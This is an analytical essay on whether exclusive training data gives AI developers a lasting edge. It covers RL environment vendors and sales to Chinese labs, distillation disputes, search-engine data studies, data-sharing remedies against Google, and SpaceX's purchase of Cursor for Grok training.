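Barber and Denain cite a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. If it bought exclusive rights to all of them at five times the ordinary price, $800 million of the first $1 billion would pay for exclusivity. That is about 4% of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026. Anthropic might have been willing to pay much more, but the comparison suggests that a developer can keep many environments to itself for a small fraction of what it spends on chips.

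### Resale

Exclusive contracts may already be less common. In January 2026 SemiAnalysis wrote that most of the young environment companies it had listed served their customers exclusively. Later that year, large vendors were selling standard products. Scale AI's catalogue, *Frontier Training Data. Ready Today*, offers datasets and environments "off the shelf", with delivery in weeks. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, an account in Forbes's Bosnian edition of a Forbes investigation, says such products are especially profitable because the vendor can sell each one many times.

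ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reported in November 2026 that American vendors were selling roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese AI developers. It connected nine companies with these sales, which EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) lists as Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible.

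The evidence varies by company and does not show that all nine sold RL environments. It is fairly specific for Mercor. ChinaTalk saw data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba, and an anonymous source at a Chinese developer said the company bought from Mercor. For Surge AI, ChinaTalk relies on the same source, its own inconclusive evidence about Tencent, and Forbes and SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis had said it believed Surge sold to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, but it did not publish proof.

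The $500 million total is less certain than the existence of the trade. Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It is an estimate of what the six largest Chinese developers spend each year on all data labelling, of which environments are only a part.

Reporters have tied much smaller sums to particular vendors. AfterQuery reportedly earns half of its $100 million in annual revenue from Chinese customers. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) repeats Forbes's finding that Chinese customers supplied about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which would be about $40 million a year at the $2 billion annual rate Mercor reached that quarter. Together the two companies would account for about $90 million, less than a fifth of the estimate, so either other vendors sell a great deal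 or the estimate is too high. Kulikova's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that in December Mercor's head put the Chinese share at under 1% and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

It is also unclear how much these purchases improved Chinese models. SemiAnalysis believes that access to Surge's environments played a huge part in the progress of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Mercor, which sells training tasks, reported a rare measurement in a guide it published in September 2026. After Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was trained on 1,928 tasks written by Mercor's specialists, its success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. The guide doesn't mention a purchase by Alibaba.

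A buyer of proven environments also avoids using compute to test bad ones. ChinaTalk says that Chinese developers have reportedly bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI for this reason. It cites a study in which rollouts took more than 70% of the time spent on RL, and says that rollouts need a lot of fast memory, which Chinese chips lack. The buyer must save less than 70% of RL time, because good environments need rollouts too. If a developer would otherwise waste a third of its rollouts on faulty tasks, it could learn as much from two-thirds of the rollouts by using only proven tasks, a compute multiplier of 1.5 for that part of training.

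Even an exclusive contract doesn't stop vendors from using what they have learned. A vendor that isn't allowed to resell its replica of PowerPoint can build another one for the next client and avoid the bugs and grading mistakes of the first. Surge advertises "RL environments built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work". According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic sometimes advises its suppliers on how to build environments, and that advice may also help their other customers.

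Developers have reacted by changing suppliers and hiring their own staff. Scale AI, a data supplier, had more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, citing Reuters, says Google planned to leave Scale after Meta bought a large stake in it in June 2025. SemiAnalysis reports that several other developers also mostly stopped using Scale, to keep Meta from seeing which data they wanted most. OpenAI has been building an in-house data team.

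American export controls cover advanced chips but put no comparable limits on training data. In October 2026 Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, a free-market advocacy group, called for targeted restrictions on selling such data to Chinese developers. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor intends to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more of these developers as customers. A ban would cut them off from experienced suppliers, but perhaps not for long, since SemiAnalysis found Chinese investors trying to set up cheaper domestic vendors.

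### Open collections, staff and breaches

Some environments are free. Prime Intellect, a start-up that sells training infrastructure, runs the Environments Hub, where anyone can publish an environment for others to use. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, the company's Will Brown says the aim is to give people building blocks and examples, much as GitHub does for code. Prime Intellect has also offered bounties for environments, including some based on well-known benchmarks and on textbook questions.

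Open collections are likely to be strongest in mathematics and programming, where tasks are plentiful and easy to check. They reduce what a vendor can charge for an ordinary coding task. A bank's internal procedures are much less likely to appear in them, because the people who know those procedures usually have no right to publish them.

Know-how also moves with staff. In February 2026, Mercor tried to recruit employees of its competitor micro1 with signing bonuses of $500,000, $1 million and sometimes $2 million, according to Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026). The size of these offers suggests that experienced people are harder to replace than the tasks they have already made. Data companies also use so many workers that secrets are hard to keep. Mercor alone hired about 30,000 contractors in 2025.

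At the end of March 2026, hackers claimed to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that they allegedly offered to sell it non-exclusively for $1 million, and that Meta paused its contracts with the company. It is unclear what leaked. If the files included finished tasks and graders, a buyer could have obtained the work of many experts for less than the price of a few thousand tasks, but those experts would still be writing new ones for Mercor's clients.

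### Distillation

A competitor can gain some of the benefit of exclusive data without seeing it. Suppose a company buys an exclusive copy of PowerPoint and uses RL to teach its model to design good slides. Once the model is on sale, a competitor can ask it for thousands of presentations and train its own model on them. According to ChinaTalk, the competitor then profits indirectly from the environments used to train the original model, at a much lower cost than RL.

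American companies and officials made several such accusations in 2026. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of improper distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* puts the alleged scale at more than 3.4 million exchanges for Moonshot and more than 13 million for MiniMax, both focused on coding and the use of software tools. In July, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic had introduced that model in June, so if Kratsios is right, the copying began within about six weeks. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

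Chinese officials answered the American complaints at a meeting in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the United States has used the issue to align its companies, Congress and government agencies behind a common agenda.

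Distillation is generally legal and widely used. The dispute is about collecting a commercial model's answers to train a competing product. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI's terms restrict this, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic's terms are similar. Chinese developers that publish their weights often allow it. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* points out that a Western company can therefore lawfully distill a Chinese open model, but not GPT or Claude in the same way.

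Outsiders can test for distillation only indirectly. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares a model with a reference model on the same sample text and looks for differences that training on another model's outputs might explain. DeepSeek-R1 differed clearly from an older DeepSeek model, in a way that suggested OpenAI's o1 as a source. OpenAI's own gpt-oss models also tested positive. The paper calls its findings on released models diagnostic, not conclusive, because their training data is unknown. A positive result cannot show how much the copied text improved a model.

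Distillation is attractive because it is cheap. By a rough calculation, if each of MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total of 26 billion tokens would cost $390,000 at $15 per million. Long programming sessions could multiply that several times, but the bill would still be far below the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on environments. The saving matters most to developers with few chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (then known as Zhipu AI) combined.

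Interconnect, a different newsletter from Interconnects, links the February accusations to unequal access to data. It argues that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, independent developers that struggle to get good data, used distillation as a quick substitute for the exclusive data that larger companies have.

Several analysts think distillation has contributed less to Chinese progress than the accusations imply. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, expected the use Anthropic described to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, although he noted much broader use by Moonshot and MiniMax. Beren Millidge accepts that answers from frontier models give a student model an efficient start in reasoning, but argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that they are far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April that distillation can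 improve a model only to a limited extent, and pointed to Chinese developers' published innovations.

A White House memorandum of 23 April claimed that models distilled without permission do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this no longer always holds, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1. Both claims can be true of different models, because a student model that only imitates its teacher will probably fall short of it, but can overtake it in a particular field if the developer adds RL afterwards.

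Distillation therefore mainly shortens how long a data advantage lasts. Only the company with an exclusive training environment benefits from it until the company releases the model. Competitors can then start copying the results within weeks, though rare skills are harder to copy than common ones because they appear in few answers. A company that keeps a model for internal use avoids this copying but earns nothing from selling access.

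### When tasks become too easy

RL tasks lose value even if nobody copies them, because a model learns almost nothing from tasks it has mastered. How soon that happens depends on the model. The best commercial model already solved most of a sample of DeepSeek-V3.2's agent tasks, while an earlier DeepSeek model solved few of them and could still learn a lot from them. Tasks that the leading developer has finished with may therefore suit a developer a year behind. Reselling old tasks can help followers catch up, though it won't put them ahead.

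The software in a training environment stays useful longer than the tasks written for it. SemiAnalysis notes that developers buy a copy of a website once and reuse it for later models, since a person or program can write harder tasks for it. They also keep records of earlier rollouts and use them in midtraining. But website copies are a weak barrier to rivals. OpenAI has bought hundreds of them at about $20,000 each, and at that price a competitor could buy 300 for $6 million.

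New models also make substitutes cheaper. ChinaTalk suggests that after a while, instead of buying a slide-making environment from a vendor, a developer might just as well ask GPT-6 Astra to produce good slides or even to build the environment. OpenAI's terms may not allow a competitor to do this. Vendors know their products are losing value, so they have a reason to sell quickly to as many customers as possible. Cheap substitutes are most likely for tasks where a program can check the results, and least likely where only an expert can judge the work.

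### Comparing the lifetimes

Nobody has measured how long these advantages last, so the periods in the table are rough judgements.

| Data | What usually ends the advantage | Likely lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive text, code and records | The owner sells to others, a copy leaks, or competitors find a substitute | Several years |
| User logs, as a reward signal | The model changes | Hours to weeks |
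| User logs, as a source of tasks | Users' needs change, or the tasks become too easy | Months to a few years |
| RL tasks | The model masters them, or the vendor resells them | Months to about two years |
| Copies of software for RL | A competitor builds or buys its own copy | Months for common software, years for private systems |

Text stays useful longest because a new model has to learn the same facts as the old one. A company can use a private archive of engineering reports in every pretraining run for a decade, although the reports may become outdated and may add little to the model's general ability. Private code can serve as both pretraining text and a source of bug-fixing tasks, and it remains useful as text after the model has mastered the tasks.

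Logs vary the most in how long they stay useful. Users' reactions go out of date as soon as the model changes much, as with Cursor's Composer. Users' requests stay useful longer, but last year's requests come from people using a weaker model, who may have asked it for easier things.

A steady supply of new data can give a company an advantage for much longer than any single batch. A popular product brings in new requests every day, and a good team of experts can write harder tasks as soon as the model can solve the old ones. A competitor that obtained a full copy of a company's logs and environments would catch up for a while, then fall behind again unless it had comparable users and experts of its own.

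## Have data advantages concentrated markets before?

If a popular product brings in new data that makes it better and more popular, a small lead could grow into a monopoly. Economists have studied this possibility for more than a decade. Their best evidence comes from web search, where Google has about 90% of the world market.

### The feedback loop

An ordinary network effect is direct, as when a telephone becomes more useful because another person gets one. Data works less directly, because a company first has to learn something from its customers and build it into the product. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes two forms of this learning. In across-user learning, a company pools many customers' data, so one person's clicks improve another person's search results. In within-user learning, the product adapts to an individual,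 as a music service does when it learns a listener's taste.

Across-user learning favours the company with the most customers, while within-user learning makes existing customers harder for rivals to win over, because a new product would have no data on them.

A simple calculation shows when the loop leads to monopoly. Suppose a search engine gains one percentage point of market share through advertising. The extra data improves its results, which attracts another g points of share. Those users bring more data, which attracts g² points, and so on. If g is less than 1, the total gain is

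1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

With g = 0.5, one point grows until it levels off at two. If g is 1 or more, the gains don't die out and the market tips, meaning nearly everyone ends up with one company. The size of g depends on how much the extra data improves quality and how many users that improvement attracts. The loop therefore fades if more data stops helping or if users don't notice the improvement.

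In Hagiu and Wright's model, a company's advantage depends on the shape of its learning curve, how that curve compares with its competitor's, how much data has accumulated and what customers expect. Expectations matter because people may choose the leader today if they think it will improve faster. In a policy article for the consultancy Oxera, Hagiu and Wright conclude that data network effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in.

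Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, are more pessimistic. In their model, two companies repeatedly decide how much to invest in quality, and user data makes each improvement cheaper. Such markets tip toward one dominant company "under very mild conditions". If the smaller company invents something better, the leader can imitate it at lower cost and retake the lead. Investors foresee this and don't fund the smaller company, so the leader has little reason to innovate either. The calculation with g leaves out this effect on investment.

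A challenger can sometimes improve without user data, contrary to what the argument assumes. Yahoo, which sorted websites by hand, led web search in the 1990s. Google overtook it with a method that ranked pages by the links between them and needed no user data. Google began to use click logs only in 2001, and by 2003 it led the market.

### How quickly extra logs lose value

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated a learning curve for Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They tracked 43,991 queries for a year, choosing ones that had not appeared in Bing's records during the previous year. They measured quality by the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result. Clicks can change for reasons unrelated to data, such as fading interest in a news story, so they counted only changes that came from Bing putting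 a different page at the top.

After n searches for a query, the estimated gain in its click-through rate is

gain = 0.0056 × (n^0.0542 − 1) / 0.0542

Because the exponent is so close to zero, the gain rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of n. The formula gives these values, in percentage points:

| Searches so far | Total gain since the first search | Average gain per search since the previous row |
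|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 0.0020 |
| 10,000 | 6.7 | 0.0002 |

Each search between the first and the tenth adds about 700 times as much as one between the thousandth and the ten-thousandth. Despite these diminishing returns, a search engine with ten times as many searches for a query as a smaller rival stays 1.4 to 2 points ahead on this curve, whether the rival has seen the query once or a thousand times. The gap would disappear only if the curve became flat.

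### Why rare queries matter most

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, found that the curve does become flat for popular queries. For the study, Cliqz, a small German search engine, produced results for 5,000 queries from one week in April 2020, keeping its algorithm fixed and changing only the amount of click data. It used 12 amounts, from all its data down to 0.1%. With a tenth of the data, for example, the algorithm treated a link that ten people had chosen as if only one had. Assessors then rated results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine they came from.

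For popular queries, Cliqz needed about 20% of its data to reach its best quality, which was comparable to Google's. Its results for rare queries were much worse, and they were still improving when it used all of its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones.

The rare queries were the least popular 95% of distinct queries. People in the Cliqz sample typed each one only about once a week on average, but together they made up 74% of searches. A small search engine can therefore match Google on common queries and still disappoint its users on most searches.

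Whether a query is rare depends on how many users a search engine has. An engine with a hundred times as many users as Cliqz would typically get about a hundred searches a week for a query that Cliqz receives once a week. Allcott and colleagues found that about 39% of searches on Bing, which is much larger than Cliqz, were for queries that people typed fewer than 100 times in a year. As an engine grows, it has enough data for a larger share of its searches.

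The experiment shows that more data improved Cliqz's results, but not that enough data would have made them as good as Google's, because Google may also have a better algorithm for rare queries or a more complete index of the web. Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts of data, so the experiment probably understates the harm from having less. Klein and colleagues also describe an experiment in China in which a smaller search engine lost access to the market leader's data, and the click-through rate on its search suggestions fell by 4.6%.

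### Knowing the searcher as well as the query

Counting searches may understate a large company's advantage, because some searches are more informative than others. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, studied records from Yahoo and found that a search engine learns more from each search when it has more data on the person searching. For example, if two people with similar histories search for "jaguar" and one clicks on a page about cars, that click is good evidence that the other also wants pages about cars.

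An earlier draft, *Data Network Effects* (2019), describes the records, which cover about 80 million searches by 29 million users for 67,000 different queries over 32 days in the summer of 2010. A search counted as successful if the user's last click was on the top result. Schäfer and Sapi compared queries that started with a success rate of 25% and received 10,000 searches during the period. The success rate rose by about 8 percentage points when the people searching had long histories on Yahoo, and by about 4.8 points when they had short ones.

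Nobody assigned users to queries at random, so the difference could partly reflect the kinds of queries that frequent users type. The measure of history is also crude, because the records identify people by browser cookies and are a sample in which the average user appears only three times. The draft cites a study by Chiou and Tucker that found no sign of worse results when search engines kept personal data for less time. If the draft's own finding is right, though, a company that can combine records from search, email and maps may learn faster than a competitor with as many searches.

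### Would Google's data help Bing?

Better results strengthen the loop only if they attract users. To test this, Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 people in the United States who searched the web on desktop computers, and recorded their searches with a browser extension. Among Google users who only had to choose a search engine, 1.2% chose Bing. Among those offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted. When the payments ended, 33% of those who had switched chose to stay with Bing, and most of them said it was better than they had expected.

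The extension reversed the order of Bing's search results for some of the people paid to use Bing. They noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's market share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points (standard error 2.9), so the true effect could be zero or as large as 9 points.

Allcott and colleagues combined these responses with Bing's learning curve to predict what would happen if Bing received Google's data on queries and clicks. Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, or 13 more clicks on the top result per thousand searches. Google's share of the American desktop market would stay at 88.9%, whereas correcting people's mistaken beliefs about Bing's quality would lower it by 9.2 percentage points.

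When Allcott and colleagues included in their model the feedback loop in which users generate data that improves quality, the effects of other policies on market share became only about 1% larger. This implies that g is roughly 0.01, far below the level at which a market tips.

Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative. It applies a curve estimated from new queries to all queries, leaves out how Google might respond, and covers only desktop searches by paid survey participants. Three of the researchers used to work at Microsoft Research, one has consulted for Google in litigation, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data. But even when the researchers assumed the strongest response to quality that their estimates allow, sharing data had a small effect compared with removing mistaken beliefs and inertia.

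The Cliqz and Bing results are compatible because more data helps a tiny search engine a lot with rare queries, while Bing already has years of logs and gains less. Better results may also fail to win users who never try the product. Klein and colleagues call data sharing necessary for competition in search but probably not sufficient.

They also point out that Bing's market share hardly changed after Microsoft added ChatGPT to it in February 2023, and they take this as a sign that data matters more than algorithms. The Bing experiment suggests another explanation, that most people stayed with Google without finding out whether Bing had improved.

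### Orders to share search data

In August 2024 an American federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through exclusive contracts that made it the default search engine. In his September 2025 remedy decision, Judge Amit Mehta banned exclusive contracts but let Google keep paying for default placement, and he rejected the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He also ordered Google to give qualified competitors parts of its search index and some data on how users interact with its search engine. AI developers can qualify if they compete with Google in search. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the data sharing in the meantime. The government appealed too, in February.

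The European Union imposed a similar duty by legislation. Under the Digital Markets Act, which the EU has enforced since March 2024, other search engines can ask Google for data on queries, clicks and rankings. Google has to anonymise personal data and offer fair terms. The law refers to providers of online search engines, so it is less clear whether makers of chatbots that also search the web can receive the data. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must comply, including whether chatbot providers are eligible.

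AI developers could benefit from this data more than Bing would, because a developer that has just built a search tool has few click logs of its own and so is closer to Cliqz's position. The data would help the developer's tool find the right web pages, especially for unusual questions, but would probably do much less to improve its model's ability to write code or reason about what it finds.

Economists disagree about whether such duties help consumers. An early version of *Competing with Big Data* (2017) shows that markets need not tip if competitors share their user information. Hagiu and Wright warn that mandatory sharing can unintentionally leave customers worse off. For example, a company that must hand over what it learns from new customers has less reason to attract them with low prices. This objection applies less to the orders against Google, because Google collected most of its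 data long ago and doesn't charge users for search.

### Governments as holders of exclusive data

A company can also get exclusive data from a government. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied Chinese companies that sold face-recognition systems to the police. A company with such a contract may get access to surveillance video, which it can use to train other products.

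A contract also brings money, experience and political connections, so comparing companies with and without contracts would not isolate the effect of data. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared contracts that gave access to a lot of data with those that gave access to little. They used the police agency's capacity to record video to estimate how much a contract made available. Their triple-differences design compares the change in a company's output after the contract across two further groupings, so that influences common to all contracts cancel out.

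The 2021 working paper by Beraja and colleagues reports that companies with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software than companies with data-poor ones, and more software for government too. The explanation is that data is non-rival even within a company, so video that helps identify suspects can also help train a system that lets staff into an office.

The number of products is an indirect measure of ability, and the study does not show that the market became more concentrated. Face recognition is also an unusually favorable case for a data advantage, because the police hold large amounts of exactly the data the commercial product needs. Tax files or health records could have a similar effect in accounting or medicine, but would add little to a general-purpose model's skill at programming.

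The study shows that a data advantage can arise without a feedback loop. A company that starts with few customers can overtake competitors if the state chooses it as a contractor. The state can give the same data to one company or to many. According to the working paper, a surveillance state's demand for AI may promote growth but also distort innovation and infringe on civil liberties.

### From search engines to general-purpose models

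Language models depend less than search engines on earlier records of the same request. The search engine Cliqz relied on counts of which links people had chosen for the same or a similar query, so it had little data to use when a query was new. A language model can answer a new question by drawing on its pretraining. Logs of rare requests still help a developer find faults, but a competitor without them is at less of a disadvantage than a search engine without click data.

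User feedback on AI products is also harder to use than search clicks. A final click on the top result is a clearer sign of success than most replies to a chatbot, and search engines record it at almost no cost. Clicks probably stay useful for longer than the reactions Cursor trains on, because a page that answered a question last year often still answers it. Competitors can also use distillation to acquire some of what a model learned from its users.

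User inertia probably carries over better from search to AI assistants. People who receive an assistant with their phone or office software may never try another, just as most Google users had little experience of Bing. Within-user learning could strengthen this effect if an assistant stores details of a person's projects and preferences. Businesses that test several models on their own work are likely to respond more strongly to quality than people who search the web, which would raise g. No comparable experiment has measured g for AI models.

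A lead in data also protects a company less against a different kind of product. PPC Land, a trade publication on search marketing, reports that a team at Bocconi University studied browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Search to different groups of users at different times, which let the team estimate that wider access reduced traditional searches by 9.4%. ChatGPT Search had far fewer search logs than Google, but it could answer many questions directly instead of listing links.

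## Does data concentrate AI capability independently of hardware?

A company with excellent data may be no stronger than its share of the world's chips suggests. It may have bought the data with the same money that pays for chips, or its competitors may have data that is just as good. Data affects who holds capability independently of hardware only under three conditions:

- Developers with equal compute end up with models of different ability because their data differs. Otherwise data can't change the ranking at all.
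- A developer that lacks the data can't get it, or a good substitute, with money or compute. If it can, the richest developers will also have the best data, and a table of chip holdings will still show roughly who is ahead.
- Competitors can't copy the data, or what a model has learned from it, before it goes stale. If they can, the ranking may change for a few months and then change back.

An independent effect can also make capability less concentrated. For two developers A and B, with training compute C and compute multiplier m, the ratio of their effective compute is

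(C_A ÷ C_B) × (m_A ÷ m_B)

Suppose A has four times B's compute. If A's data multiplier is also twice B's, A has eight times B's effective compute. If B's multiplier is instead twice A's, A has only twice B's effective compute, and comparing their chips alone would overstate A's lead.

### Testing each kind of data

The entries in this table are judgements based on the evidence about each kind of data.

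| Data | Better model at equal compute? | Out of reach of money and compute? | Safe from copying until stale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive text, code and records | Probably in narrow fields, though nobody has measured it directly | Sometimes: publishers sell licences, but Google and X restrict use of their platforms | Mostly |
| User logs, as a reward signal | Yes, for behaviour inside one product | Mostly: a competitor needs its own users | Yes, because reactions go stale so quickly |
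| User logs, as a source of tasks | Yes, for the kinds of request they contain | Partly: a competitor can write or buy similar tasks | Partly: distillation copies some of the results |
| RL environments for common software | Yes | No: vendors sell them | No |
| RL environments for private systems | Probably, in that field | Often: an accurate copy takes inside knowledge | Partly: distillation copies some of the results |

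RL environments have some of the largest measured effects, but any developer with a budget can buy most of these environments. Users' reactions are much harder to buy, and their measured effect on general ability is small. Private records and private systems in narrow fields come closest to meeting all three conditions.

A popular product, such as the one SpaceX bought in 2026, may be worth more than any dataset taken from it, because a steady supply of new data protects a lead for longer than any single batch.

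### A company with chips and a company with users

At the start of 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI had one of the world's largest computing clusters, Colossus, but few customers. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February and now calls its AI unit SpaceXAI. According to The Decoder's *Musk's SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to fix xAI's coding gap*, xAI lagged behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding, and in March it hired two former Cursor executives.

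Musk ranked the leading models in court in May, putting Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google, the Chinese open models and then xAI, according to *Elon Musk Is Unleashing SpaceX’s New War Chest*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. The ranking was informal, but he placed the Chinese models above his own even though their developers have generally had trouble getting enough advanced chips.

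Cursor, by contrast, was short of compute rather than data. Its annualised sales rose from $1 billion in 2025 to $4 billion in early June 2026, and its users produced a huge supply of logs. But in an April post about training with SpaceX, Cursor said it had been "bottlenecked by compute". Composer 1.5, the second version of its programming agent, had used over 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the first. Composer 2, which started from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, had added further pretraining.

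That month, the two companies announced a deal under which Cursor would train its models on Colossus and SpaceX got an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year. If SpaceX did not buy Cursor, it would reportedly pay $10 billion. *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, an analysis by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, describes the deal as an exchange in which Cursor got large-scale dedicated compute and xAI got a massive dataset of developers' edits.

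SpaceX agreed in mid-June to buy Cursor entirely with shares. It said at the time that SpaceXAI had been training a model jointly with Cursor "for the past few months" (Fortune, 2026). The model, Grok 4.5, came out on 8 July. The purchase closed on 14 August, so SpaceXAI was using Cursor's data well before SpaceX owned the company.

The value of the logs can't be worked out from the $60 billion price, because SpaceX also acquired a successful product, corporate customers and a team of engineers. The price was 15 times Cursor's annualised sales, compared with about 29 times in November 2025, when investors valued the company at $29.3 billion. Before the April deal, other investors were planning to invest at a $50 billion valuation, which already included whatever they thought the data was worth.

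### What went into Grok 4.5

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", covering existing software and developers' interactions with agents. Two trillion tokens of this exclusive data would make up a tenth of a 20-trillion-token pretraining run, but neither company has disclosed the total number of training tokens for Grok 4.5.

The rest of the training data was broader than for Composer 2.5, a coding specialist. It included research papers, science and engineering tasks, and other professional work. Cursor and SpaceXAI also used RL on problems too difficult for frontier models. An engineer specified each problem and a way to check the solution, and large groups of agents then built, tested and refined the training environment. Cursor says some of these environments would otherwise have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

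Grok's independent test scores improved sharply from version 4.3 to version 4.5. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. Its reports *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (April 2026) and *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (July 2026) give the models scores of 53 and 54, but on different scales, so the two can't be compared directly. The July report puts the improvement at 16 points, which means Grok 4.3 must have scored 38 on the newer scale.

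Grok 4.5 scored 76 on a separate index for coding agents, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and just below Anthropic's Fable 5. The AI unit that built it had been struggling with coding in April and was now close to the best.

It is tempting to credit Cursor's data, but much else changed between the two models:

- Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor.
- SpaceXAI trained it on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and also worked on filtering and deduplicating its data, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*.
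- The developers used RL on newly built, difficult environments.
- Cursor's engineers took part in the training. SpaceXAI had meanwhile laid off many of its own staff, including xAI's founding team.
- The coding index tests each model together with the software that runs it as an agent, so better software can raise the score too.

Grok 4.5's results on a test of factual knowledge suggest that model size mattered a great deal. It answered 52% of questions correctly, up from 35% for Grok 4.3, and records of programmers at work are an unlikely source of so much general knowledge. The model's hallucination rate also rose, from 25% to 54%, and Artificial Analysis says this combination is common in larger models.

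Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, can't settle the question either. The developers accidentally trained Grok 4.5 on an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an unfair advantage on that test. Cursor left the result out of its comparison and said the size of the effect was unclear.

Later versions kept improving after the change in data. Grok 4.6 came out in August and scored 61, 5 points above Grok 4.5 and 23 above Grok 4.3 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a still larger base model and a longer RL run weighted toward problems that take many hours. The company reports that the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of long command-line tasks, rose from 20.3% for Grok 4.6 to 37.6% for Grok 4.7. SpaceXAI already had access to Cursor's data when it built Grok 4.6, so compute probably explains more of the improvement from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7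 than data does.

To measure how much the logs contributed, SpaceXAI would have to train Grok 4.5 again with the same compute but without them. Nobody has published such a comparison. I suspect that Cursor's data and expertise made a real difference to coding, and that most of the 16-point gain on the general index came from the larger model and the additional training.

The case is easier to judge by whether money can buy missing data. SpaceX got the data it lacked first through a partnership with Cursor and then by buying the company for $60 billion. Few other developers could have afforded that. The same sum would cover four years of the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX for computing capacity. After the purchase, no other developer could buy the same stream of data unless SpaceX agreed to sell it.

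### OpenAI withdraws access, then restores it

The purchase also created a risk to the data supply, because Cursor's users could choose among models from several developers. If a competitor removes its model, users who prefer that model may leave, and Cursor would no longer collect their logs.

On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end its contract with Cursor. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI set the cutoff for 12 November, the latest date it could, and said it would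 give Cursor no new models in the meantime.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. The loss would therefore have been small at first, and programmers could have kept using the models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly.

OpenAI never cut off access. It extended the deadline on 12 November, and SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. The agreement brings the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, to the product and adds stronger protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

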